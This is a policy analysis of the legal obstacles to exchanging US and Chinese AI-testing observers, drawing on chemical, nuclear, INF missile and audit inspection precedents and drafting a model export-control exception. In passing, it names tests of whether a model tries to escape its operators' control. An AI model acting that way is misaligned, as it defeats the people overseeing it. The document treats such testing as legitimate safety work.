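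The missile and audit inspections are the more useful precedents because those inspectors reported to the country that sent them, as an AI observer would. Chemical and nuclear inspectors work for international bodies and must not pass what they learn to their home governments.

| Agreement | Main legal obstacle | What dealt with it | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | US export controls and limits on searching private property | An exception in the export rules, and a statute with a warrant procedure | An international organization in The Hague |
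| Nuclear safeguards | Secrecy of weapons work | An exclusion that keeps inspectors away from it | An international agency in Vienna |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Closed military sites and the risk of arrest | A treaty with escorts and immunities | The other government |
| Audit inspections in China | Chinese limits on giving records to foreign regulators | An agreement between regulators, then a revised Chinese rule | The US audit regulator |

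### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants. The United States and China both joined in April 1997, days before it took effect.

Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled reactor to a foreign inspector is exporting the technology. Paragraph (d) of License Exception GOV, as the eCFR sets it out, solves this for OPCW inspectors. It authorizes the release of controlled technology relating to an inspection site, including when:

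- foreign members of the team look at American equipment or facilities
- someone explains controlled technology to them, in the United States or abroad
- they apply abroad what they learned in the United States

The last item is unusually generous, since an inspector who learned in Ohio how a plant handles a phosphorus compound can use that knowledge at a plant in Shandong the next year. An AI observer would need a similar clause with wider terms, because paragraph (d) covers only official inspection work under the convention, and she would also be writing to her own ministry.

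The exception depends on the inspector's job and very little on nationality. A Chinese inspector can generally see what a British one can, except for certain military items, which only nationals of close partner countries may see. As a general condition, hosts and inspectors must strictly protect confidential business information.

Paragraph (d) does not cover samples taken in the United States. US Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), which put the treaty into effect, is stricter still and forbids sending such samples to any laboratory outside the country for analysis. In an AI test, the nearest equivalent to a sample is a copy of the model or a set of transcripts. Under the same rule, an observer could read the transcripts at CAISI and check them on American machines, but not take them out of the country.

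#### Entering a private plant

An export exception does not give inspectors the right to enter a factory. Most of the plants that the OPCW inspects in the United States are private, and the Constitution protects their owners against unreasonable searches. The 1998 act therefore requires the State Department to authorize every inspection and notify the owner in writing. For a routine visit, it must send the notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible afterwards. The owner can then refuse the inspection "for any reason or no reason".

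If the owner refuses an inspection, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine visit, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant once officials show that the treaty covers the site and that the OPCW chose it properly. A challenge inspection, in which one country accuses another of cheating, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which a foreign government's suspicion alone would not establish.

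An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. The president can also object to an individual inspector if he reasonably believes that her presence would endanger national security or the economy, and no court can review his decision.

For some plants, the State Department and the OPCW agree beforehand which areas, computers and records inspectors may see. CAISI could use a similar agreement for an observer, but the owners of the models would want to help write it. The 1998 act lets plant owners help prepare for the negotiations.

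The act also protects companies' secrets. A company whose confidential information leaks can sue the US government, and once it has made a basic case, the government must disprove it. The act requires sanctions of at least ten years on a foreign inspector whose conduct makes the government liable. It also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests, which are one of the difficulties CAISI would face in accepting Chinese data. OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably ask for all these protections before letting a Chinese official watch a test of an unreleased model.

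U.S. law still lets the president refuse an inspection altogether if he determines that it may threaten national security. The convention gives governments no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who did so could put the United States in breach. If Congress copied the clause into a law on AI observers, Beijing would surely want the same power, and either government would be most tempted to use it when it had something to hide.

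#### Managed access and immunity

The convention also lets the host protect secrets during a challenge inspection through managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can also let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

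The same methods could make some level 3 inspections possible. To check whether a project is safety research, an observer might choose 20 of 2,000 training files at random and read them on the host's screen, with passwords and unrelated projects hidden. The host could hide a company's training methods while still showing what the project trained its model to do. This would be harder than covering a control panel, because the observer may need to see the secret part of a training file to answer her question.

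OPCW inspectors also have most of a diplomat's protections during a mission. The host government may not arrest or prosecute them or search their papers. Inspectors must still respect local law, and the head of the OPCW can waive their immunity. These protections apply in China too, so an inspector who asks a factory manager there a sensitive question does not run the risk of arrest that an AI observer would face without an agreement.

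China declared that it once had a small chemical weapons program and had dismantled it, and by 2016 the OPCW had carried out more than 400 inspections in the country. China has its own reason to want the inspectors, who verify that Japan destroys the chemical weapons its army abandoned there in 1945. The US State Department has nevertheless declined for several years to certify that China complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing research on toxins and drug-like agents.

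Routine inspections were unlikely to settle that dispute because they mostly cover declared plants. The remedy would be a challenge inspection, but no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

#### Why governments agreed, and what AI lacks

Both governments accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because every other member had to accept them too. American chemical companies had helped to shape the rules and supported the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The companies expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States didn't join.

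The convention lists chemicals and sets quantities above which a plant must declare them, so an inspector can check whether a plant made what it reported. Governments have no comparable list of forbidden AI models or training methods. The 1998 act also puts research data off limits unless the convention requires access, and an observer in an AI laboratory would mainly be looking at research.

There is also no neutral body like the OPCW to inspect AI laboratories. A Chinese chemical weapons inspector in Ohio works for the OPCW in The Hague, so American officials can accept her without agreeing that Beijing may read her notes. An international AI inspectorate could offer the same assurance, but the two governments would have to create it.

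### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards, but does not require them of the five nuclear powers it recognizes, including the United States and China. President Johnson volunteered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to safeguards, mainly to persuade countries such as West Germany and Japan that the checks would not put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

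After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden much of a weapons program. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country reports more of its nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places. The United States signed its version in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004 and Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006. The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the signing. An AI agreement that took as long would be badly out of date by the time observers arrived.

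#### The national security exclusion

The American protocol includes the IAEA's full standard text but excludes agency access to activities of direct national security significance, and to places and information connected with them. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. The protocol also allows managed access around such activities and to protect commercial secrets.

The 2006 act strengthens the exclusion by barring anyone from declaring a Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance to the IAEA or opening it to the agency's inspectors. Nothing in the act permits the disclosure of classified information or restricted nuclear data to them. US officials must accompany inspectors at all times, and the government must assess the counterintelligence risks at inspected sites at least every five years. As with chemical inspections, a private owner can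 insist on a warrant.

Congress never had to work out how to show secrets to a foreign inspector, because it kept the secrets outside the inspection regime. That does little harm in the nuclear case, since everybody knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and IAEA inspectors are not there to establish that. The same exclusion would undermine an AI observer's work, because a dishonest project would be among the first things Washington excluded.

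China's arrangement is more limited. It volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection in 1989, and in 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Its version mainly requires China to report on its nuclear cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

#### The nuclear paragraph of the export rules

Paragraph (a) of License Exception GOV is much narrower than the chemical paragraph. It lets exporters send goods and software to the IAEA's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo and to Euratom, the European nuclear agency, in Luxembourg. The agencies can take these items to any country for safeguards work if they keep control of them and return them afterwards. The paragraph excludes sensitive encryption and the most sensitive goods on the control list, and it does not cover technology that an inspector learns about by sight or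 conversation.

Nuclear inspectors can work without such a provision, partly because the Energy Department controls most exports of nuclear technology and has a standing authorization for work under the American safeguards agreement. Inspectors also need less explanation than an AI observer would, because they can do most of their job, such as weighing containers, checking seals and reviewing camera footage, without knowing how the plant works.

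If the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a new paragraph for AI observers, copying the nuclear one would be a mistake. The copied wording would let CAISI send testing software to a laboratory abroad, but it wouldn't let a tester in Maryland explain controlled source code to an observer sitting beside him. The chemical paragraph already covers such explanations.

Safeguards also depend on counting. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb, and its inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves. Someone can copy a model's weights in minutes, so a perfect count of the files at CAISI would not show whether another copy existed elsewhere. Computing time is easier to measure, but the total does not show what the hosts used it for.

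### Resident inspectors at missile plants

From 1988, American and Soviet officers lived beside missile plants in each other's countries. They had much the same legal problem as an AI observer would, because they worked for a rival government, stayed for long periods and sent home regular reports.

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to The American Conservative's *When We Were Nuclear Inspectors*, the Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections for decades because it feared the inspectors would be spies. Gorbachev badly wanted the new American missiles out of Western Europe, and Washington would not sign without thorough verification. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reports that Moscow accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle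 around the Reykjavik summit of 1986, and had accepted data exchanges and inspections by July 1987.

In August 1987 the United States dropped its demand for short-notice inspections of any suspect site, partly because US agencies did not want Soviet inspectors in their most secret buildings.

#### Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had first stages that looked alike and traveled in similar railcars, so American inspectors had to check the missiles as they left the plant. They could tell them apart by the second stage, which measured 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25.

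Each side could station up to 30 inspectors for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. On July 2, 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived in Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, where a company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States had no plant like Votkinsk, so it offered Magna for reciprocity.

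Inspectors could not enter either plant. At Votkinsk, they patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter in pairs and watched the gate around the clock, with Soviet escorts present for every measurement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The inspectors could weigh and measure large vehicles and use an imaging machine on railcars that might hold a missile. Eight times a year, they could look inside an open missile canister.

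#### What the treaty did for inspectors

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, addressed most of the legal problems that an AI observer could face.

| Risk for an observer | The INF rule |
|---|---|
| The host rejects her | Each side proposed up to 200 resident inspectors, and the other had 20 days to reject names |
| Her visa never comes | The host issued visas within 30 days, valid for at least 24 months |
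| Police arrest her or search her papers | She had diplomatic-style protection, which continued after she left for her official acts |
| She may not report home | She needed permission from her own government, and no one else, to disclose what she learned |
| The host suspects her of abusing her position | The two governments consulted, and if the host found that she had broken the inspection rules, her government had to withdraw her at once |

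The rule on disclosure is the most useful for AI. It bound inspectors to the government that sent them, whereas a security clearance would have bound them to the host. They could report their findings to Washington or Moscow but could not make them public.

The agreements also protected hosts. Escorts could accompany inspectors throughout their stay and controlled most of their movements. Resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometers from the site with their escort's permission, but only for leisure. The host examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival and locked anything unrelated to the inspection in a store that neither side could open alone. Escorts took photographs at the inspectors' request, and each government kept a copy.

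The resident team gave its escorts a factual report each month, in English and Russian, and the host could add written comments but could not delete anything. The same procedure could reduce the danger to an AI observer reporting from China, because her hosts would see the facts and could dispute them before anyone accused her of stealing them.

Because the Senate approved the INF Treaty, it had the force of federal law in the United States. Neither government had to repeal its spying laws to admit the other's officers, because each promised not to use those laws against people on an agreed list. The United States still took precautions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported that counterintelligence officers would be among those meeting the Soviet teams. American missiles were also based in five allied countries, so Washington needed a separate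 agreement with those governments before Soviet inspectors could go there.

The arrangement survived at least one serious dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to CargoScan, the American imaging machine at Votkinsk. The two sides agreed to technical and operational changes that addressed the Soviet concerns without weakening the checks, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the machine was working by the end of March. The treaty also had a joint body for settling such questions, the Special Verification Commission, which began meeting in Geneva in June 1988.

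The treaty's resident inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and no inspector visited under it after that. The United States withdrew in 2019, after years of accusing Russia of violations, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

INF inspectors could work from outside the building because they could measure a missile's length and weight. An AI observer at the gate would learn almost nothing. She would have to go in and read the research, and the treaty's negotiators denied inspectors that kind of access. The treaty is therefore a good model for her legal status but a poor one for the access she needs.

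### American inspections of Chinese audits

Beijing and Washington negotiated only one of these precedents directly with each other, and it concerns accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms, both American and foreign, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years China refused to let it inspect auditors on the mainland, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

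An auditor's working papers can reveal a lot about a Chinese oil company or its government customers. China's securities law bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and requires official approval before anyone gives them securities records. A 2009 rule on confidentiality also required Chinese regulators to take the lead in on-site inspections. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms in 2012, the affiliates answered that handing over their papers would break Chinese law. An engineer in a Shanghai AI laboratory could give an American observer a similar reason for refusing to share information.

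#### The threat of delisting

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would remove a company's shares from American markets if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. Yiu, in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*, counted about 170 companies at risk.

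On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls it the most detailed agreement the board had reached with China. It let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers, and interview the auditors. PCAOB chair Erica Williams credited the delisting law for the agreement.

China described the same agreement differently. Its securities regulator said that the Americans would obtain documents through the Chinese authorities, whose officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts could be accurate, since a Chinese official can hand over a complete file and attend an interview without interfering. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the two governments have not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check either account against it. Keeping it confidential may have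 made it easier for each side to present the result as a victory. A confidential agreement would be risky for observers in AI laboratories, because an observer accused of exceeding her permission would want to point to a public text.

#### What inspectors saw in Hong Kong

The first inspections took place in Hong Kong from September to November 2022. According to Yiu, Beijing had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. TMTPost reported that the board chose KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm without consulting the Chinese government, and that inspectors saw complete working papers and took testimony. The selection included state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

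The two firms audited about 40 percent, by market share, of the Chinese companies whose auditors the board had been unable to inspect, according to CFO Dive. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits they reviewed and in three of the four at PwC. Williams said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. The high rates also suggest that the inspectors saw real files, since they would probably have found fewer deficiencies if the host had carefully cleaned the files first.

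That December the board withdrew its earlier findings that China had denied it access. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* says this could save hundreds of companies from delisting. Beijing had already reduced its exposure to inspection. Two weeks before the August agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A government could likewise move its most sensitive projects out of the institute before AI observers arrived.

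#### The 2023 rule

China changed its confidentiality rule only after the first inspections. The securities regulator proposed a revision in April 2022 and issued the final version in February 2023, jointly with the finance ministry and the agencies for state secrets and archives. The new rule took effect on March 31. It dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections and directed foreign requests through cross-border cooperation between regulators.

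The other controls stayed in place. Companies and auditors still need approval to hand over anything containing state secrets and must follow secrecy procedures for work secrets. Working papers that auditors produce in mainland China must ordinarily stay there. Beijing could make the change without amending the securities law because that law had always allowed records to go abroad with official approval. Article 36 of the Data Security Law similarly bans giving data to foreign enforcement bodies only when there is no official approval.

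#### Since then

PCAOB inspectors returned to Hong Kong in June 2023 to review about a dozen audits, including those of Didi and Tencent Music (Taipei Times, 2023). That November the board fined PwC's Hong Kong and mainland firms $4 million and $3 million, its first settlements with Chinese firms since the delisting law (Murphy, 2024). Beijing did not end the inspections in response. The board was still issuing reports on individual firms in the region at the end of 2025, and a PCAOB notice lists one on Da Hua, a mainland firm.

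American officials have since become more suspicious. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new members of the board would look into whether China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, made the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board since the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he spent four days there, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the chairman of the securities regulator and a vice finance minister. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

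Beijing agreed to these inspections because its companies stood to lose access to American investors, and Congress had written the penalty into law with a deadline. China's AI institutes do not sell shares in New York, so the same penalty would not affect them. Washington's strongest commercial pressure on Chinese AI is its control of advanced chips, but it kept chips out of the September 2026 talks. If it offered chips in return for observers, it would give up a restriction that many in Congress regard as a security measure in its own right.

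The audit inspections are also one-way, since Chinese officials do not inspect American accounting firms in the United States under the agreement. An exchange of AI observers would require Washington to open its own institute too. Audit inspectors can also judge a file against the standards that the board publishes and auditors must follow. An AI observer reading a training log has no agreed standard for what safety research should contain, so the host could answer almost any suspicion by saying that its researchers work differently.

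## Which rules would have to change, and who could change them?

The commerce secretary could open levels 1 and 2 to a Chinese observer at CAISI without changing any published regulation, and could open most of level 3 with one new regulation. Congress would mainly need to act on nuclear weapons data and on legal protection for companies that want it before they show their work to a foreign official. Chinese statutes already let officials approve most of what an American observer would do, but it would be hard for her to make sure that an investigator will later respect the approval.

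### Obstacles and remedies

The first table assumes that the Chinese observer works for an organization that is not on the Entity List, because Beijing can choose whom it sends.

| Chinese observer at CAISI | What stands in the way | Instrument needed | Who holds the power | British official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: meetings and published models | Commerce's approval of foreign guests; a visa | No new rule | Commerce Department; State Department for the visa | Nothing new |
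| Level 2: use of an unreleased model | The developer's secrets; controlled code or production methods in the model's answers | The developer's written consent; a license for risky tests | The developer; Bureau of Industry and Security | The developer's consent, and fewer licenses |
| Level 3: weights, code or sensitive test materials | The deemed-export rule for listed cyber code and pathogen technology; the developer's secrets | A license, or a regulation backed by a US-China agreement; a statute if companies want legal protection | The Bureau, with other departments on licenses; Congress for a statute | The developer's consent; existing exceptions cover most items |
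| Level 4: classified cyber tests | Executive orders on classified information; disclosure policy | A presidential order | The president | A decision to release the information to Britain |
| Level 4: nuclear tests | Atomic Energy Act; bar on Chinese visitors at the weapons laboratories | A treaty, and an agreement under the act | The president, the Senate for the treaty, and Congress, which can block the agreement | The 1958 agreement may already cover it |

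The second table covers the American observer, who may also need US export permission to explain unpublished CAISI methods to her hosts.

| American observer in China | What stands in the way | Instrument needed | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Possibly the ban on giving data to foreign law enforcement bodies | An invitation and an approved list of what she may report | The host and its ministry |
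| Level 2 | Trade-secret law; the open definition of espionage | The developer's permission, approved reports, and immunity for official acts | The developer; industry and state security ministries; State Council for immunity |
| Level 3 | State Secrets Law; Data Security Law; technology export controls | Secrecy review, technology license and data assessment, ideally under one agreement | Secrecy administration; commerce ministry; Cyberspace Administration; State Council |
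| Level 4 | State Secrets Law | Secrecy approval and a confidentiality agreement naming CAISI, probably under a treaty with immunity | Secrecy administration and Party leadership; NPC Standing Committee if the treaty departs from a statute |

The officials negotiating with each other control few of these instruments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for Washington, but the Asia Society notes that his staff is small and that his department has not traditionally had a major role in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees CAISI, the guest program and the export rules. In November Bessent played down earlier differences he had voiced with Lutnick over chip restrictions, AsiaOne reported. An observer agreement would need Lutnick's active support because his department would have to carry out nearly all of it.

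China has a similar gap. Its foreign and commerce ministries can take part in talks, but the Asia Society says they lack the authority to align the military, security and economic-planning systems. The Ministry of State Security, whose officers could arrest the American, would have to commit itself separately. The Asia Society says Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, could be a key player. He holds posts in the Party's national security commission and in the commission above the internet regulator, so he is one of the few people who could get several of these bodies to approve the same text.

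Remedies that need a treaty are unlikely soon. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders took these positions in November. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. The near-term question is therefore how much the two governments can do with approvals, licenses and regulations.

### The least change that would open each level

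Level 1 needs no change in the law. A senior NIST official has to find that the visit benefits the agency, which should be easy for joint work on scoring methods. In China, the host and its ministry have to approve a list of what the visitor may send home. The two governments could rehearse in a third country first, perhaps in Geneva, where they held their 2024 AI talks. Each team would bring a published model and test the other's. Even this would be new, because according to the Asia Society, US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

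At level 2, the choice of test matters more than any rule. Biological, radiological and nuclear risks are legally among the worst subjects to start with, because of the controls on pathogen methods and nuclear weapons data, although the Asia Society suggests they may be the most tractable early subject, since neither government wants these weapons to spread. Cyber tests can involve controlled attack code. A test of whether a model tries to escape its operators' control would produce much less that appears on the Commerce Control List, and Sheehan includes this among the abilities for which the two countries could usefully share testing approaches.

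The commerce secretary should also promise to exempt named observers from any future letter like the one sent to Anthropic in June 2026, since such a letter could end a test halfway through. The American observer in China would need the developer's permission, an approved form for her reports, and immunity for her official acts.

For level 3, the smallest American change might be one sentence in the regulation stating that License Exception GOV covers a US-China observer agreement. It is uncertain whether an observer program would qualify now. The Bureau of Industry and Security resolved the same uncertainty about NASA's Space Act agreements in the text of the regulation, and it could do the same here. The legal basis would be weaker, because a statute authorizes NASA's agreements but none provides for foreign observers at CAISI.

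That sentence would also protect the program if the Bureau put AI models in the 0Y521 holding category, a likely future restriction, because this part of GOV is one of the few license exceptions that would still be available. The sentence would not cover the observer's reports to Beijing or help a company that wanted to show her something without a government contract. A dedicated exception would cover both cases.

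China could open much of level 3 by stating in the final version of its technology catalogue that observer programs qualify for the automatic joint-research licenses. The secrecy review and the data assessment would remain, but the two governments could agree on deadlines for them.

Level 4 requires no rule change, because a president could admit the Chinese observer to a classified cyber test by signed order. But the observer would return to China knowing which attacks the NSA can recognize. A parallel unclassified test is a better option, though an imperfect one. Nuclear tests should stay closed unless the two countries conclude a treaty whose verification requires the data.

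### An AI version of the chemical-inspection exception

The chemical exception is the best starting point because it covers what a foreign inspector sees and hears. The Commerce Department created it without a separate act of Congress for the export rules. Its 1999 regulation, *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention; Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, modified an existing license exception so that hosts could release technology to inspectors at American chemical sites.

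An exception for AI observers, in plain words, might read as follows:

1. An observer is a person whom a foreign government has named under a written observer agreement and whom the United States has accepted.
2. An AI safety institute, or a company helping it, may show or explain to an observer any technology or source code that relates to a test and a place listed in the agreement.
3. This permission covers whatever a model produces during a listed test, even if nobody could have classified it beforehand.
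4. An observer may send her government the kinds of findings listed in the agreement, and may use at home the general knowledge she gained.
5. This exception does not permit anyone to hand over model weights, full transcripts, production methods for pathogens or toxins, or classified information.
6. The institute must have the owner's written consent before it shows a company's material, and the observer's government must keep that material confidential.
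7. An order that restricts foreign access to a model does not apply to observers unless it mentions them.
8. If the Bureau suspends this exception, it must tell the observer's government at once. The observer may still report listed findings that she obtained before the suspension.

The second clause is modeled on the Bureau's chemical rules, which define an inspection site as a place specifically identified in an inspection request or facility agreement. A vague phrase such as "CAISI facilities" would leave testers unsure whether they could answer questions in shared areas like the cafeteria.

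The third clause has no chemical equivalent, since a reactor's output is far more predictable than a model's. If the host had to stop and classify every answer, it could not run the test with an observer in the room. The clause is risky because a model might produce something far worse than anyone expected. The fifth clause limits that risk for pathogens and toxins, so CAISI would have to screen answers on those subjects before the observer saw them.

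China hawks in Congress would probably object first to the fourth clause. Unlike a chemical inspector, the AI observer would report to Beijing, so her permission has to specify which findings she may share. It could reasonably include scores, computing hours and digital fingerprints, but probably not a detailed account of how testers drew out a model's hidden abilities.

A clause about Entity List employees would be harder to write. A license exception lifts only some of the regulations' general prohibitions and refers to part 744 for restrictions on particular users. Part 744 contains both the Entity List rules and the military-intelligence rule behind the June letter, so the seventh clause would need a matching amendment there. The chemical treaty also required several changes, and a government list titled *Export Administration Regulations* shows amendments to the parts on scope, general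 prohibitions, the control list and license exceptions.

The same exception contains a second precedent, its paragraph on the International Space Station. As of December 2025, that paragraph still let companies send certain parts at short notice to launch sites in Russia, as well as in France, Japan and Kazakhstan, but only to people involved in the launch. The Bureau has thus written a permission for one named project with a rival government, though it covers spacecraft parts and not technical explanations.

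The legal work could take a few months or a few years. The United States ratified the chemical treaty in April 1997, and the export exception followed in May 1999. Interim rules requiring American plants to admit inspectors came out in December 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), and the Bureau did not issue the final version until 2006. The Bureau can move much faster when the administration wants it to, as with the November 2026 chip rule, which took effect before the public had commented.

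### What Beijing would have to promise

An approval protects an observer from an espionage charge by making the transfer of information lawful. To work in practice, it would have to cover four things.

The approval should first describe her task, stating that CAISI sent her to gather listed information and report it to Washington, and that Chinese officials do not regard CAISI as an espionage organization or an agent of one. The Ministry of State Security decides who counts as either, so a letter from the host laboratory would give her little protection unless the ministry also signed it.

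The approval also has to cover the documents and data the observer may take notes on. It should list them and include a finding that none is a state secret, a work secret or a document that the Counter-Espionage Law protects. It should also state that CAISI is not a foreign law enforcement body under Chinese data law.

Her hosts need protection as much as she does, so the approval should name the staff who may answer her questions.

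The approval should also cover mistakes. If a report repeats something the observer heard over lunch, the hosts should be able to object and ask CAISI to delete the detail. Officers should not detain her or stop her from leaving while the two governments discuss it. If they cannot agree, she goes home. Beijing should also promise that withdrawing an approval affects only future work, so that a report that was lawful when written cannot later be treated as an offense.

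An administrative promise like this would probably be enough for level 1, where the observer handles public material and has little to hide or lose. It is too weak for level 2 unless she also has immunity. The promise would help her argue that she acted lawfully, but she would be doing so from detention, before officials who may have political reasons to reject the argument. A court could decide that she had exceeded the approval, and the trial would probably be closed.

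Immunity for official acts needs no new legislation, since China's 1986 regulations already allow it. Level 3 also requires a published agreement between the governments, because the observer's work there would involve several laws that different agencies enforce. If the agreement's terms differed from a Chinese statute, the NPC Standing Committee would have to ratify it. Ratification would also be the best available protection for the observer's Chinese colleagues, who cannot claim a foreigner's immunity.

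The same gap is a problem for anyone who wants insiders to report violations. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that informants in the nuclear safeguards system have no protection from their own governments unless national law provides it. The EU has extended its whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act. The MIRI draft also raises the possibility of an agreement that would make retaliation for AI whistleblowing a ground for refugee protection, but China would be very unlikely to sign it. An observer agreement should therefore require observers to refuse documents slipped to them, even though they would lose some of the best evidence of cheating.

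### Why equal texts could give unequal safety

Suppose both governments adopt the same rule: "An observer may report her findings on the agreed tests to her government." In Maryland, the rule would mainly determine whether she needs a license. If officials thought a report went beyond the agreed tests, the Bureau could revoke her permission, and she would most likely lose her badge and go home. In Beijing, the same disagreement would be about whether she had spied. A state security officer would decide first, and he could stop her from leaving in the meantime.

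The United States has many rules that keep foreign observers out, but a lawyer can list nearly all of them, find the official who grants each exception, and sometimes take a dispute to court. China has fewer separate prohibitions that affect an observer, but they depend more on officials' judgment, so an American who follows every written rule can still be unsure whether she is within the law.

The June letter to Anthropic and NIST's unpublished limits on foreign researchers show that US restrictions can be hard to foresee too. A Chinese scientist considering a posting in Maryland may also remember the case of Wen Ho Lee. Beijing therefore has grounds to ask for immunity for its observer as well.

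American promises are also less durable. The Bureau can revoke any license exception without notice, a new president can reverse an executive order, and Congress can attach a ban to a spending bill. The Asia Society notes that US agency leadership changes with each administration, and that the 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the last change. A Chinese promise might last for decades if the leaders want to keep it, or end as soon as they change their minds.

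A sensible agreement would give both observers the same rights but add practical protections where the danger is greater. The American could start with two-week visits, check in daily with the embassy, and keep her notes only on a computer that her hosts can inspect. Beijing might find these precautions insulting, but they would be easier to accept than an agreement that openly gave the American more rights than the Chinese observer.

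### The case for and against opening up

Opponents of admitting foreign observers first raise the risk of theft. An observer could learn how a test works without copying a file, and Americans already suspect China of taking their AI technology. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes accusations of AI theft as part of the background to the September talks. Few officials would have wanted to approve a Chinese visitor in November, when Washington was also following reports that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Straits Times reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and that Nvidia's board saw no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets.

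Sheehan partly accepts the premise. In some areas, he sees a fine line between learning how to test for an ability and learning how to build it. He would weigh each technique separately. If one would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. By that standard, CAISI could share its rules for scoring refusals, but it should be much more careful with a method for drawing out hidden hacking skills, which may also help someone build them.

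The theft argument is weak at level 1. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that China has been the Americans' largest partner since 2017. Two officials comparing scores on a public model would add almost nothing to that exchange. The comparison with research collaboration does not apply at level 3, where observers would see unpublished work, which co-authors of a published paper often never make public. The argument is also weaker for an American observer in China, since Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

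The danger to staff applies mainly to Americans in China. American officials may find this objection the hardest to answer, since some German drug inspectors refused to travel there. Immunity would reduce the danger to the observer but not to her Chinese colleagues. Limiting the exchange to levels 1 and 2 would put far fewer Chinese colleagues at risk.

Both governments say they want reciprocity, but differences between their institutes make an equal exchange hard to arrange. CAISI tests models itself, while CnAISDA leaves testing to some of its members. The Asia Society sees no sign that those members work as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI does with American ones. A Chinese observer at CAISI could therefore see more than an American observer at one of CnAISDA's members.

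The two sides could balance this by counting tests instead of postings, with Washington admitting an observer to one test of an unreleased model for each one Beijing opens. Some in Washington would go further and relax chip controls in exchange for access. Sheehan opposes such a trade, arguing that a half-hearted concession on safety would not produce real progress.

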